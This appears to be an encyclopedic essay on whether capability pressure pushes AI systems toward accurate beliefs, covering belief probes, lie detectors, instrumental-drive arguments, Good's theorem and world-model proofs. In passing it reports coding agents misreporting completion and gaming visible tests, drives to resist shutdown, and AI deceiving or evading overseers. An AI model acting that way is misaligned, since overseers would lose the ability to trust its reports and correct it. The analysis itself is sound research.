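# Whether Capability Pressure Pushes AI Systems Toward Accurate Beliefs

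## What it means for an AI system to have accurate beliefs

An AI system that performs well has to get a good deal of the world right. A chess program has to track where the pieces are, and a system that repairs software has to track what the code does. AI safety researchers and philosophers of mind disagree about how much accuracy capability requires. Some expect that whatever makes AI systems more capable will also make their beliefs more accurate. Others think a system can become very capable despite large errors in its beliefs, or even partly because of them. "Capability pressure" refers to the processes that select or adjust a system to do better at tasks. The dispute matters most to people who hope to rely on what AI systems tell them, since even a perfectly honest system will pass on falsehoods if its beliefs are false.

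Suppose a developer gives a bug report to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The agent writes a patch, estimates a 72% chance that it works, decides that is good enough to submit without further testing, and tells the developer that the bug is fixed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) opens with an agent that gave the same estimate before any code existed, and a second agent, monitoring the work, that gave 78% halfway through. In the paper's tests, the true success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and all three models overestimated their chances.

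Four things may not match in this example: the information about the patch in the agent's internal activations, the estimate of the odds behind its decision to submit, its message to the developer, and whether the bug is gone. For instance, the activations may carry the information that the patch mishandles empty input, but the estimate may not draw on it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that some builders claimed to have finished when their own records contradicted this. An agent can also make a sincere misreport, in which it reports exactly what it believes but is wrong.

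Accuracy is how closely a belief matches the facts, and measuring it for probabilities takes many cases. Suppose an agent gives every patch a 72% chance of working, but only 27% work. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the patch works, 0 if it fails), is about 0.40. An agent that always said 27% would score about 0.20, and one that knew which patches work would score 0. The agent that always said 27% would be perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often patches work, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish the patches that work from those that fail.

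### Whether language models have beliefs

A belief, in the functional sense, is an internal state that represents how things are and guides what a system predicts and does. The system doesn't have to be conscious or ever state the belief. For example, if a state inside the coding agent represents the patch as likely to work, and the agent uses that state to decide whether to submit or keep testing, then the state is a belief. As *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, carrying information is not enough to make a state a belief. A belief also has a standard of correctness, which is truth.

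Some critics deny that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues in 2021 called such a model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together likely word sequences without any model of the world. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth because it only predicts sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about firms. Similarly, telling true claims from false ones could be a good way to predict the next word. They conclude that whether models do this is largely an empirical question.

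In a newer sceptical argument, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the agent's message about the bug has no literal meaning. But their argument applies more to what the agent says than to the state that led it to submit the patch, so that state could still be a functional belief.

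Functionalists also disagree about how much a state must do to count as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that someone who bases the requirements on everyday psychology should fairly readily accept that language agents have beliefs, while someone who bases them on the detailed workings of human minds may not. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations separately from dispositions to act. They argue for the representations but find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive.

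The most direct evidence on dispositions so far comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They put 16 requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision they used the formula

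logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z). The chance of a "yes" therefore rises steadily with belief. If a model's answers had nothing to do with one another, no such number could predict them.

When the researchers inferred z from some of a highly capable model's answers and used it to predict the rest, they ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all these results and still decline to use the word "belief". A more important limit is that they tested coherence rather than accuracy. A coding agent that says 72% for every patch and bets accordingly is perfectly coherent, even though its estimates are wrong.

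They also sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with the preceding reasoning. The coding agent's belief about its patch is thus a state of one running instance, and another instance of the same model might hold a different belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly ties what users address to the thread of a conversation. His term "quasi-beliefs" lets people discuss such states without first settling whether the models have minds.

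### What each kind of pressure scores

Training begins with next-token prediction. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. If a token follows a given text with frequency q, the average loss is lowest when p equals q, so training rewards accurate probabilities about text. When a programmer on a forum posts a faulty patch and writes "fixed", the loss is lower if the model gave "fixed" a higher probability, even though the patch doesn't work. Knowing which patches work often helps with such predictions, but not always. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that good text predictors should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025)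 explains the errors as failures of classification, in which a model that cannot tell facts from incorrect statements will generate some of both.

Task reward is based on finished work. The agent attempts a software repair, an automatic check runs the tests, and training reinforces whatever the agent did in the attempts that passed. The agent's estimate of its chance of success affects the reward only by changing what the agent does. If the agent would submit the repair as readily at 30% as at 72%, both estimates earn the same reward. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the software works. The builders in *AgentSWE* fitted their programs to the test cases they could see and delivered programs that looked complete but did not work.

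In preference training, human raters or a model that predicts their ratings compare several responses to one prompt, and training shifts the model toward the responses that rate higher. The ratings depend on how a response seems to the rater, so a developer may rate "the bug is gone" above "this will probably work" whether or not the bug is fixed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that these methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear". Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, raise the possibility that preference training distorts the probabilities a model states while other quantities still determine its decisions.

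Developers add a further pressure when they compare candidate models on benchmarks and keep the ones that score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, that give full credit for a correct answer and none for anything else, including an admission of uncertainty. On such a test, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above 0. If a wrong answer instead lost c points, guessing would raise the expected score only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), or 75% for c = 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the dominant benchmarks score uncertain answers. The incentive mainly affects what a system says, since an agent with flawless private estimates would guess just as often under all-or-nothing grading.

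### How researchers measure beliefs

Since an agent's report may differ from its belief, researchers have looked for other ways to detect beliefs. One is the probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The researcher feeds the model many sentences with known truth values and records the activation vector h at the last word of each. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If the probe also works on topics it wasn't fitted on, it may be detecting the model's own representation of truth.

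A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have found a representation of truth, or it may have found something else that coincides with truth in its training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a well-known probe on LLaMA 30b, a model from 2023. At the last layer, it classified scientific statements with 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, and it rose only to 53% after they added other negated sentences to the training set. More varied training sentences can rule out some of these coincidences, but researchers can only label well-settled claims, and among those, the true ones are nearly always the ones that people commonly believe and textbooks state.

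A probe can also extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster does well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the reversed forecasts are hardly the uncle's beliefs, since he follows his own advice when he buys shares. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by shifting its activations along the supposed truth direction and seeing whether its answers change.

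Forced-choice questions are simpler. The researcher gives the agent two statements, "the patch works" and "the patch fails", and records which one it picks. This takes little effort to run and score, but it still measures what the agent says.

An agent's bets and choices are better evidence of the beliefs it acts on than its stated probabilities are. If p is the probability that a patch works, a bet that gains r points if it works and loses one point if it fails is worth taking when pr − (1 − p) is positive, that is, when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). An agent that accepts at r = 2 but declines at r = 1 has shown a probability between 33% and 50%, provided that it cares about points. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that models do, because a model cannot collect its winnings and might not value them. Yamin and colleagues use a test that makes no assumption about what the model values. Applied to patches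 that the agent rated at 70%, the test would compare those it chose to submit at once with those it chose to check again. If the patches it chose to check were worse as first written, its choices contain information that the stated 70% leaves out. In the medical diagnosis tasks that Yamin and colleagues used, models' choices did contain such information, though only a little for the strongest models.

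The last approach looks for consistency across contexts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) have a model assert a claim, challenge it by saying that many experts disagree, and ask further questions whose answers depend on the claim. If the model believes the claim, it should maintain it when challenged and reason from it when answering the other questions. But many things besides belief are also consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann tried a kind of probe that is trained without truth labels and requires only that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Most of their probes met this requirement by detecting which sentence contained the negation, and their accuracy stayed close to chance.

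### Belief and role-play

All of these measures are complicated by how well language models play characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing apparent deception by such systems as role-play, so that one can say the character believes something without saying the model does. Suppose the coding agent's instructions describe it as a brilliant engineer. It may then give high estimates because a brilliant engineer would, and it may bet, choose and defend itself in the same character. Its behavior would be consistent across the measures even if it were only performing well. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, add that theories of role-play often don't specify what they predict, which makes them hard to test against the hypothesis of real belief.

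Experimenters can make a model role-play by accident. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a researcher tells the agent that its last ten patches failed and its estimate drops, the agent may have changed its belief or may be playing a role.

Probes that look inside a model can miss falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models to test whether eight existing probes would flag falsehoods told in character. Half the answers were given in the character of, say, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed, especially when true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions, so the instructions no longer indicated which answers were false.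 Further tests put truth in conflict with three things that usually accompany it: a sentence's probability, its fit with the current character's beliefs, and its compliance with instructions. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts together with answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three, which suggests that the earlier failures were due at least partly to training data.

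Their work also depends on deciding whose belief counts. They define a model's default belief as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This convention is sensible for safety purposes, but on some accounts the assistant is just another character. The functional definition suggests testing instead how widely a state guides the agent's choices. A confidence that guides them in every setting functions as a belief, whatever its origin, but one that disappears once the agent stops playing the engineer was only part of the role. No one can check every setting, and detectors that do well on prompted lies can fail elsewhere. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on models trained to hold hidden beliefs opposite to what they say. The three that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse there than on prompted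 lies. The fourth, which reads the model's written reasoning, still did well, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Three positions

One position is that capability pressure makes beliefs more accurate, because a system that misjudges the world will sooner or later fail at its tasks. Another is that the pressure corrects only the beliefs it tests, so a coding agent may master code and remain badly wrong about its own chances of success. A third is that the pressure produces useful distortions, since overconfidence can keep an agent working and ignorance can sometimes give it an advantage over others.

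## The case that capable agents come to hold true beliefs

People who expect capable AI systems to hold accurate beliefs usually give two reasons. First, an agent pursues its goals more successfully when it has its facts right, so it has a motive to find things out. Second, training corrects a system whose false beliefs make it fail, whether or not the system has any motive to learn.

### Knowledge as a means to an end

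In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has reason to improve its software, protect its goal from change, stop people from switching it off and gather resources, because all of these lead to more or better chess.

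Two items on Omohundro's list involve the pursuit of knowledge, though it isn't a separate item. A system that intends to rewrite its own code has to understand itself first, so it will build a careful model of how it works. It will also tend to become rational in the economist's sense. That means acting as if it assigned probabilities to outcomes, updated them by Bayes' rule as evidence came in, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

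Irrational agents waste resources, which gives them a reason to become rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Someone whose probabilities don't add up will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Rivals look for such weaknesses, but Omohundro points out that they create pressure to fix only the ones they are currently exploiting. He expected a self-improving AI to remove every irrationality it could find in itself, as long as doing so didn't take too many resources.

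*Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by Bales, describes this as a surprisingly simple way to make predictions about advanced AI. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that it is too simple, because the theorem behind it shows that other agents or the environment can exploit irrational agents, but doesn't directly show that an AI will be driven to become rational. Even if an AI did become rational in this sense, it would only be coherent, and a coherent agent can still have badly wrong estimates. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from such an agent, but anyone who knew the true odds would still win money from it on average.

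Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, comes closer to a claim about accuracy. He calls a subgoal convergent if achieving it would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, and he discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He includes knowledge under cognitive enhancement, arguing that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" as a means to their ends because better information tends to produce better decisions.

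Bostrom chose "many" deliberately. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to know much itself. Learning takes time and storage, some agents might have final goals that involve not knowing something, and ignorance can help an agent make commitments to others. Incoherent probabilities do little harm to an agent that never bets. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches permanently and then digests part of its own brain. His thesis therefore supports accuracy about whatever bears on an agent's goals, when it is worth the resources it takes, and gives no reason to expect it elsewhere.

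### What information is worth

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good formalized part of this case by proving that an agent that maximizes expected utility never lowers its expected payoff by taking free information before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

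Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 10 for shipping a patch that works, −30 for shipping one that fails, and 0 for holding back. The true chance that the patch works is 0.7. Shipping therefore yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so an agent with an accurate estimate holds back and gets 0. An agent that believes the chance is 0.9 expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so it ships the patch and loses 2 on average. If the agent can first run, without penalty, a test that always reveals whether the patch works, it ships only working patches and gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

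Good's proof covers imperfect tests too. Let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's probability for each hypothesis (here, that the patch works or fails), uᵢⱼ the payoff of act j if hypothesis i is true, and Eₖ the possible results of the test. An agent that chooses now can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

and an agent that looks first can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

An agent that acts before making an observation has to choose a single act without knowing the result. If it observes first, it can choose the best act for each result. It can still choose the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse by looking first, and it expects to do strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever the result.

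For instance, suppose a test passes 90% of working patches and 20% of faulty ones. The accurate agent ships after a pass and holds back otherwise, so the test is worth 4.5 to it (0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 30). If the test passed 80% of faulty patches instead, shipping after a pass would lose 0.9 on average, so the agent would hold back whatever the result. The test would then be worth nothing to it, even though a pass would still make its estimate slightly better informed.

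Good proved that an agent should expect to gain by looking at evidence, but that expectation is based on the agent's own probabilities. This limits what the theorem can show about truth, because an agent that is wrong about its sources can also be wrong about the gain. Suppose the accurate agent believes a test is perfect, but the test passes half of all patches at random. The agent expects to earn 7 by using the test. Instead, it ships half of its patches and loses 1 on average. Without the test, it would have shipped nothing and lost nothing.

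False beliefs can also weaken the motive to correct them. Suppose running the perfect test reduces the payoff by 4. The accurate agent would run it and gain 3 on average. The agent that puts the patch's chance of working at 0.9 expects 5 from testing first (9 minus 4) and 6 from shipping at once, so it skips the test and loses 2 on average. An agent certain that its patch works would expect no benefit from any test. This is a problem for relying on agents' own motives to make them accurate, since the coding agents in the tests described earlier greatly overestimated their chances.

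Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, examine the theorem's other conditions. Gathering the information must use up nothing of value, including time and other opportunities, and must not affect the events that decide the payoff. A test that might corrupt the database the patch is meant to repair would violate the second condition. The agent must also update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and know that it will.

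One surprising counterexample to the theorem that an agent should never prefer to avoid free evidence involves a single agent and a clock with one hand and sixty unmarked positions. The agent's eyesight is accurate only to within one position either way. It can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the agent puts both at 50% and buys neither. If the hand points to 53, looking leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the agent buys "even" and loses. Wherever the hand points, two of the three possibilities have the wrong parity, so the agent always buys the losing bet. It knows this in advance, so it should prefer not to look. The example depends on a disputed assumption, that an agent can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence it has received. It barely weakens the general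 case for gathering information, but it shows that evidence being free isn't enough to make looking worthwhile, even for a lone agent. Games against other agents are a more serious problem for the theorem, because those agents can respond to what an agent knows.

### Why training might correct beliefs but not goals

Good's agent already reasons well. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training could produce such an agent, in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to end in disaster. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) quotes the central passage: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A false belief leads to a failed prediction, which raises the loss, and gradient descent (which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss) changes whatever produced the prediction. Yudkowsky thinks the same happens to a faulty way of forming beliefs.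 Questions about the world have close to a single answer, so training pushes very different systems toward that answer.

Yudkowsky sees no equivalent for goals. Many goals are compatible with clear thinking, and a system can do well on every training case while pursuing something its developers would hate in other circumstances. Suppose one coding agent wants its software to work and another wants only to pass the tests. If the tests are good, both do well in training, and both need accurate beliefs about code to do so.

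Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), compares accurate, useful thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points, but he argues that this pull doesn't determine a system's goals. He imagines a company that trains its AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and not to resist shutdown. Soares predicts that when the AI becomes capable far beyond its training, the first lesson will carry over but the second won't. His evidence is largely an analogy with people. Natural selection shaped people for reproduction, yet clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate and not to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation of how each meal affects their reproductive success.

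### The flat-earth argument

In *Truth and Advantage*, a note published by MIRI, the research institute where he works, Soares argues that developers will find it hard to keep a capable AI ignorant of anything important. He considers an AI that could achieve some aim more easily by deceiving its operators. Developers could try to make deception useless, keep the AI from noticing that it is useful, or keep the AI from acting on what it has noticed. Soares thinks the second approach will fail because truths are interconnected, and he illustrates this with an AI whose developers want it to believe that the Earth is flat.

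An AI can reach the truth the way Eratosthenes did in antiquity. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun was directly overhead at Syene in Egypt, but about 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, about 800 kilometers to the north. That angle is a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference must be about fifty times 800 kilometers, or 40,000 kilometers. Soares adds that developers couldn't catch the discovery by watching for a faint suspicion that the Earth is round, because the AI could reach the conclusion all at once by combining trigonometry, an understanding of shadows and a map with both cities on it. Training against those precursors would ruin the AI's abilities.

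The connections among beliefs matter more than any one observation. Two shadows alone would fit a flat Earth with a small sun about 6,300 kilometers up as well as they fit a round Earth. But at a city 5,000 kilometers north of Syene, the noon sun would be 45 degrees from overhead on a round Earth and about 38 degrees on a flat one. A believer in the flat Earth could explain away that measurement, perhaps by supposing that light bends, but would then have to explain why lenses and telescopes work as they do. Each added explanation creates new ways for the belief to fail, provided that the system makes the relevant predictions and finds out whether they were right.

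In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a 2025 online supplement to their book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a developer might make an immature AI believe in a flat Earth by training it on text in which only flat-earthers discuss the subject. But they expect the belief to become fragile as the AI gets better at thinking. They argue that the real world is too complicated for an AI to store its beliefs as a table of separate facts, so a capable system needs general machinery for noticing surprises, forming hypotheses and testing them. That machinery would also work on the shape of the Earth. Even a small surprise can help expose a false belief, as when a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein discover that Newton's physics was wrong.

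Yudkowsky and Soares think a distant civilization that deeply understood minds could build a brilliant mind with one planted falsehood, but that today's methods probably can't. Their argument also fits some falsehoods much better than others. A false belief about the shape of the Earth would lead to wrong predictions about the lengths of shadows, the distances between cities and the way distant ships look on the horizon. But a false belief about what an obscure official had for breakfast in 1911 affects almost nothing, and an AI could keep it forever without making a bad prediction. They also discuss a more practical case, the hope some people have of making a dangerous AI behave by convincing it that it is in a simulation. How much that belief would affect the AI's predictions depends on how good the simulation is supposed to be. A later section covers experiments with planted beliefs, which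 test parts of this argument on existing models.

They then extend the argument from beliefs to actions. Machinery that finds ways around obstacles in a delivery network could also find ways around human overseers, and an aversion to doing so would be as fragile as the belief in a flat Earth. This step is weaker, and in *Truth and Advantage* Soares says he makes the comparison "without much defense". A reader who replied to his 2022 post asked why an AI couldn't learn to think accurately long before it learned to pursue goals coherently. The reader observed that matter and energy are equivalent at a deep level, but people who learned to produce a lot of energy didn't thereby learn to produce a lot of matter. An AI might know that deception would work and still not use it, so someone can accept the argument about beliefs and reject the one about actions.

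### Where the correction comes from

The correction that Yudkowsky attributes to reality can reach a network's weights only through a training signal. If a patch passes its tests but crashes a customer's server a week later, the crash won't affect the agent's training unless someone records it and uses it.

Byrnes distinguishes correcting beliefs with new evidence from correcting them with judgment, meaning a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself chess, had a built-in simulator that determined the result of every game. Proof checkers such as Lean provide a similar check for formal mathematics. Macroeconomics, military strategy and running a business have no such automatic check. Yet people built modern mathematics without proof checkers, by noticing which ideas made sense. If AI systems have this kind of judgment, they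 can correct many beliefs that no training signal tested.

Byrnes sees some truth in the cynical reply that the fields without a referee are the ones that make no progress, but he thinks it is much too strong, since some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. Still, judgment works partly by checking ideas against other beliefs, and a set of false beliefs can fit together well. Someone who believes in a flat Earth and a nearby sun has a consistent story until a third measurement contradicts it. Byrnes also noted in 2025 that a person who sees through a bad idea can discard it for good, whereas a released model could build on that discovery only within its context window, the limited stretch of text it can work with at one time. For example, a coding agent might work out that it is overconfident but start the next job just as overconfident.

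Corrections also differ in how much they change. When the agent whose estimate is 0.9 ships bad patches and loses, training could improve its general method of estimating odds, lower its estimate for that type of patch, or make it more reluctant to ship. All three would stop the losses. With these payoffs, shipping is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.75, so all estimates below that earn the same.

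The best reply to this objection is that agents face varied stakes. If a failure meant a loss of 10 instead of 30, shipping would be worthwhile when the probability of success was above 0.5, and with a loss of 5, above about 0.33. An agent that uses one estimate across many different stakes will make the right choice every time only if that estimate is close to 0.7. It could instead learn a separate habit for each kind of job, but the more varied its work, the more habits it would need, and the less they would help with a new kind of job. The next section covers formal proofs that competence requires a world model, which develop this idea.

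*Convergence Towards World-Models* adds an informal argument for broad learning. It treats the environment as a network of causes, where the system controls some points and others determine its reward. The system doesn't know at first which facts its reward depends on, so it benefits from learning as many as it can. The further its reward lies from its actions, the more intermediate causes it has to understand. But the essay also says this learning can stall if a rule that controls something closely correlated with reward becomes so entrenched early on that a better rule can't displace it. A coding agent that learned early to satisfy the visible tests might earn most of the available reward that way, and then have little to gain from learning what makes software work for its users.

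### Whether goals really lack a corrector

Byrnes likewise argues that experiments, consistency and a preference for simple explanations can show that an idea is false in any orderly universe, but nothing comparable can show that a goal is bad. To illustrate this, he imagines Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. Ev gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which both worked well on the African savanna. When she returns, people understand genetics and use birth control. Their ability to learn carried over to circumstances she never foresaw, but the behavior she wanted did not. Byrnes cites others who think Ev should be fairly pleased, because there are many people and most still want children.

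Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarizes it, people find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI could likewise learn human preferences that apply to things no one can do yet, and check with a person when unsure. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI is robustly motivated to follow those preferences, and he doubts that the motivation would survive as the AI repeatedly discovered new ideas and options on its own. He is more hopeful while people stay involved at each step, but he doesn't expect that to last and is mostly pessimistic overall.

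This dispute is mainly about motivation. Millidge and Pope can accept that a capable AI will learn the truth, and their optimism depends on its learning what people want. If they are right, Yudkowsky is wrong about goals but could still be right about beliefs. Their comparison also shows that some knowledge is hard to get, since an AI that knows exactly what its users want may still have to run many experiments to learn how to provide it.

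The contrast between beliefs and goals is also less sharp during training than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. Training corrects goals that lead to low reward, and it doesn't correct beliefs that are false only in situations it never covers. The difference is clearer after training. If a deployed agent wrongly believes that a library function is safe, its software will eventually crash, and the agent will have failed by its own standards. If it wants to pass tests rather than help users, it can succeed by its own standards indefinitely. So even without further training, an agent that notices its failures has a reason to correct the false belief but not the goal.

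The human example supports this only in part. People had to be right about orbital mechanics to land on the Moon. But astrology, a set of false beliefs, has survived alongside accurate astronomy for centuries, even though humans have plenty of general ability to find things out. Byrnes mentions that Ev would be surprised by how intensely some people care about where Jupiter is in the sky, though he offers this as an example of a strange preference.

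## What theorems prove about the world models of competent agents

Several researchers have proved theorems based on the idea that an agent needs accurate estimates when its stakes vary. They assume that an agent does well at a large family of tasks and prove that its choices then reveal how its environment works. Such an agent must contain a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. How far this supports the view that capable systems have accurate beliefs depends on which tasks the family includes and whether such information amounts to a belief.

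### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which are devices that keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. An event in the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome z. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes vary more. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy always gives the same response to the same event.

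To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes answers one event with two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability toward the response with the more common outcome would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator can always use the same one.

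Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because a fixed rule turns each event in the system into an event in the regulator. But the rule can assign the same response to every event. For example, if an agent has to keep a server's status constant and restarting the server clears any fault, the agent can restart it whatever happens. This keeps the entropy of its status at zero without any information about the faults. Always crashing the server would work equally well, since low entropy requires only a steady outcome.

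Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the theorem's original 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. The theorem doesn't require a regulator to reconstruct a system's variables or structure from partial information, as people usually do when they make a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version in which every good regulator has a model, but that model may be trivial, and it depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe the system. The 1970 theorem therefore gives little reason to expect accurate beliefs. A stronger result needs tasks for which one fixed response isn't enough.

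### Agents that cope with change

One way to get such tasks is to keep changing the environment. The coding agent from the previous section, for example, should ship a patch only when its chance of success is above 0.75. Suppose that, with probability q, an engineer swaps the patch for one that is certain to work, and the agent knows q. If the original patch works with probability p, the chance of success is q + (1 − q)p. When p is 0.7, an agent that always chooses well starts shipping once q passes 1/6. An observer who sees it switch there can set the chance of success to 0.75 and solve for p, which gives 0.7.

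*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies the same method to a whole network of causes. Its causal model consists of arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each effect given its causes. The paper considers every change that resets or transforms one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and every random mixture of such changes. If an agent knows which change has occurred and chooses optimally under all of them, its choices determine every arrow and probability among the variables that influence its payoff, except in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

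The agent needs to know causes because correlations can break when conditions change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already been treated. If the treatment suppresses fever, for instance, a doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together will wrongly conclude that the infections have cleared up, a mistake the doctor would avoid by knowing that infection causes fever.

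When an agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible. The recovered model may then omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

This result improves greatly on the good regulator theorem, but it requires an agent that can cope with changes to every variable, and few real agents could. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. That fits a forecaster or a diagnostician better than a coding agent, whose edits change the code it works on next. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

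### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues call the full list of these transition probabilities a world model, since it is enough to simulate the environment.

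The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal consists of several simple goals to be achieved in order, and its depth n is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed by either completing a ten-step repair or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

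The agent has a failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about how the agent works or was trained, except that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

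When a goal can be met in either of two ways, an observer can infer probabilities from which one the agent chooses. Suppose the coding agent can run an unreliable test that passes with probability P. The observer asks it either to open the log first and then get at most k passes in N runs, or to open the editor first and then get more than k passes. The agent can't influence how many runs pass, so its first action is effectively a bet on whether more than k will.

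The observer repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If P is 0.3 and N is 100, the agent first bets on more than k passes, because more than 0 or 1 is nearly certain. It switches at k = 30, where 30 or fewer passes becomes more likely. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the estimate 0.3. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

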